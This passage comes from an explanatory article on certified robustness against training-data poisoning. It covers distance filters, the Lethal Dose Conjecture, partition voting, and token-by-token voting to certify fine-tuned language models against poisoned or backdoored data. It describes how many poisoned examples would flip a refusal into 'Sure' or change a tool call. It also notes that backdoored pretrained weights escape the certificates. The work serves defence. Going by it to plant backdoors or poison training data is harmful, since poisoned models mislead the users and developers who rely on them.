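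But a real developer doesn't know the true centre of a class and has to estimate it from data that includes the poison. In the one-number example, a filter that accepts values within 3 of the average would accept planted values up to 6.16 if five of the 100 values were planted, and up to 7.29 if 30 were, because the planted values raise the average. With images, the poison can also rotate the line along which the filter measures distance. When the attacker could do this with 30% poison, the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on the animals. The 7% limit no longer applied, because it was for a different filter. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image tasks against up to 5% poison.

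Their method needs a convex loss, which has no separate low points where training can get stuck, so it doesn't extend to neural networks. Calculating the limit also requires data already known to be clean. They offer the method for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

### How much poison a task can tolerate

The digits tolerated far more poison than the photographs did, and Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a general reason in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify a particular input reliably, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples on that input, up to a constant factor, where N is the size of the training set. If N is 50,000, a task that needs 1,000 examples could tolerate about 50 poisoned ones, and a task that needs 10,000 could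 tolerate about five.

Intuitively, once N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one of them on average, so the learner can't collect enough clean evidence. A more careful version resembles the earlier argument about newsletters. Suppose two possible truths require different answers on some input, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Telling them apart reliably takes at least about 1/δ clean examples, while an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing an average of δN examples. So when the two truths are more alike, the learner needs more examples and the attacker needs to change fewer.

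Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three special cases:

- **Naming clusters:** the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn what each group is called. It needs about k examples, and poisoning a share of about 1/k defeats any defence.
- **Memorising:** there are m unrelated inputs, each with its own label. The learner needs about m examples. Each input appears about N/m times in the data, and those are the only examples the attacker has to change.
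- **Bell curves:** each class forms a round cloud of points of the same width. Inputs that lie almost equally close to two centres need more clean examples and tolerate less poison, in the same inverse proportion.

It remains a conjecture for other tasks, and it assumes an attacker who targets one input and can both add and remove examples. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attackers who can only add examples and want to lower overall accuracy.

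Related limits have general proofs. They depend on α, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, and on the VC dimension d, which measures the flexibility of a class of rules by the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible combination. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if one of the rules is perfect, the best achievable error against an attacker who targets a single input is proportional to dα. If none is perfect, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error beyond that of the best rule grows as √(dα), apart from logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and α = 0.01%, dα is 1% and √(dα) is 10%.

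Only a learner that makes random choices can reach the second rate, because an attacker can drive a deterministic learner to almost certain error with very little poison. Both results agree with the conjecture that tasks needing more data tolerate less poison. However, the results describe the hardest task for a class of rules, while the conjecture applies to every task and every input.

If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible. A developer can split the data into about N/n parts before the models become unreliable, so a learner that needs half as many examples allows twice as many parts. The certificate grows with the number of parts.

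Wang and colleagues tried this by applying stronger random changes to the training images. At similar accuracy, the certificates doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs. They credit the image changes, but they also cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005 and the batch size from 128 to 16, and trained for three to five times as many epochs. Ordinary tuning may therefore have helped strengthen the guarantee, which was possible because the vote had already capped each example's influence.

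### Voting on text

Voting on a piece of text is harder than voting on a label, because a language model writes one token at a time and a change to the first token affects all the later ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the fine-tuning data into parts, fine-tune one copy of a model on each, and have the copies vote on every token before going on to the next. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that no token changes, from validity, a guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many changes to the fine-tuning data the attacker would need to produce that text.

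Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of the reply to a dangerous request. Twelve vote for "Sorry", five for "I", three for other words and none for "Sure". An attacker who switches four votes from "Sorry" to "I" makes "I" win by 9 to 8. Making "Sure" win takes seven switched votes, if "Sorry" wins ties. Many changes to a text are harmless, so the number of votes needed to force a particular word is often more useful than the number needed to change the winner.

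The largest test concerned agents that call outside tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median prompt, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool was called. The highest possible figure was 250, so almost all the models chose the same tool for that prompt.

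The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and certificates separately, so some of the wrong calls may also have large certificates.

Training the whole system took under two hours on one graphics card, but each answer took 150 seconds when the 500 models ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Enough hardware to run them all at once would remove the delay but would not reduce the total computation. Adapting only the last three layers made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

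A second test used preference data that teach a model to be helpful and harmless, divided into only 20 parts. Ghitu and Wicker report that over 90% of prompts remained protected against nine poisoned examples. This holds only for the collective certificate, in which one poisoned dataset has to work on a batch of 100 prompts at once. The table shows the share of prompts on which the attacker provably can't produce the first token of the harmful answer:

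| Model | Each prompt on its own | 100 prompts together |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The middle column is the relevant one for targeted attacks, because an attacker can use all nine poisoned examples against a single prompt. Against nine poisoned examples, the best voting method guaranteed an unchanged first token on 42% to 62% of prompts, but its stability guarantee covered an average of only 0.8 to 1.3 tokens, depending on the model.

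Ghitu and Wicker also tried a real backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate covers. In the worst case for the defence, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the vote. Voting may not explain the whole drop, because each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, and shorter training alone can keep a backdoor weak. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems that their certificates leave open.

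A few dozen examples are too few to divide. Developers usually have this little data when they adapt a model such as CLIP, which matches images with text, by showing it perhaps ten pictures of each class. For such models, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a trimmed mean. The method measures the distance from a new picture to each example of a class, drops the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then combines this average with the distance to a written description of the class.

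If the distances to five examples are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, dropping the smallest and largest leaves an average of 3.33. If an attacker replaces any one of the five pictures, the average stays between 2.67 and 4. The prediction can't change if the averages for all the other classes must stay above 4. On Tiered-ImageNet, a standard test for learning from few examples, this method had a certified accuracy of 92% against three poisoned pictures, compared with 70% for an earlier method that ignored the descriptions.

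### Fine-tuning is affordable, pretraining is not

Both methods certify only the data used to adapt a pretrained model. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor in those weights could produce 500 identical votes and the highest possible certificate.

Starting from a shared model also reduces the resources the method needs. The model had already learned the language in pretraining, so 100 examples were enough to teach it something about tools. Each copy also needed only its own LoRA weights.

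Pretraining has no such head start. The largest model in the experiments with 250 poisoned documents had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. A certificate against that many poisoned documents would require splitting the training data into at least 500 parts, even if the models trained on them all agreed. With 500 parts, each would have 520 million tokens, which is suitable for a model with 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Five hundred models of that size voting together can't match the abilities of one model 500 times as large.

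A developer could train 500 full-sized models on those small parts with about the same total computation as one ordinary run, but each would have far too little data. Giving each model as much data as the original would take 500 separate corpora and 500 pretraining runs. In either case, the developer would have to store 500 large models and run them all for every token. Even one pretraining run is a major expense for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and enough data of the same quality for 499 more runs may not exist.
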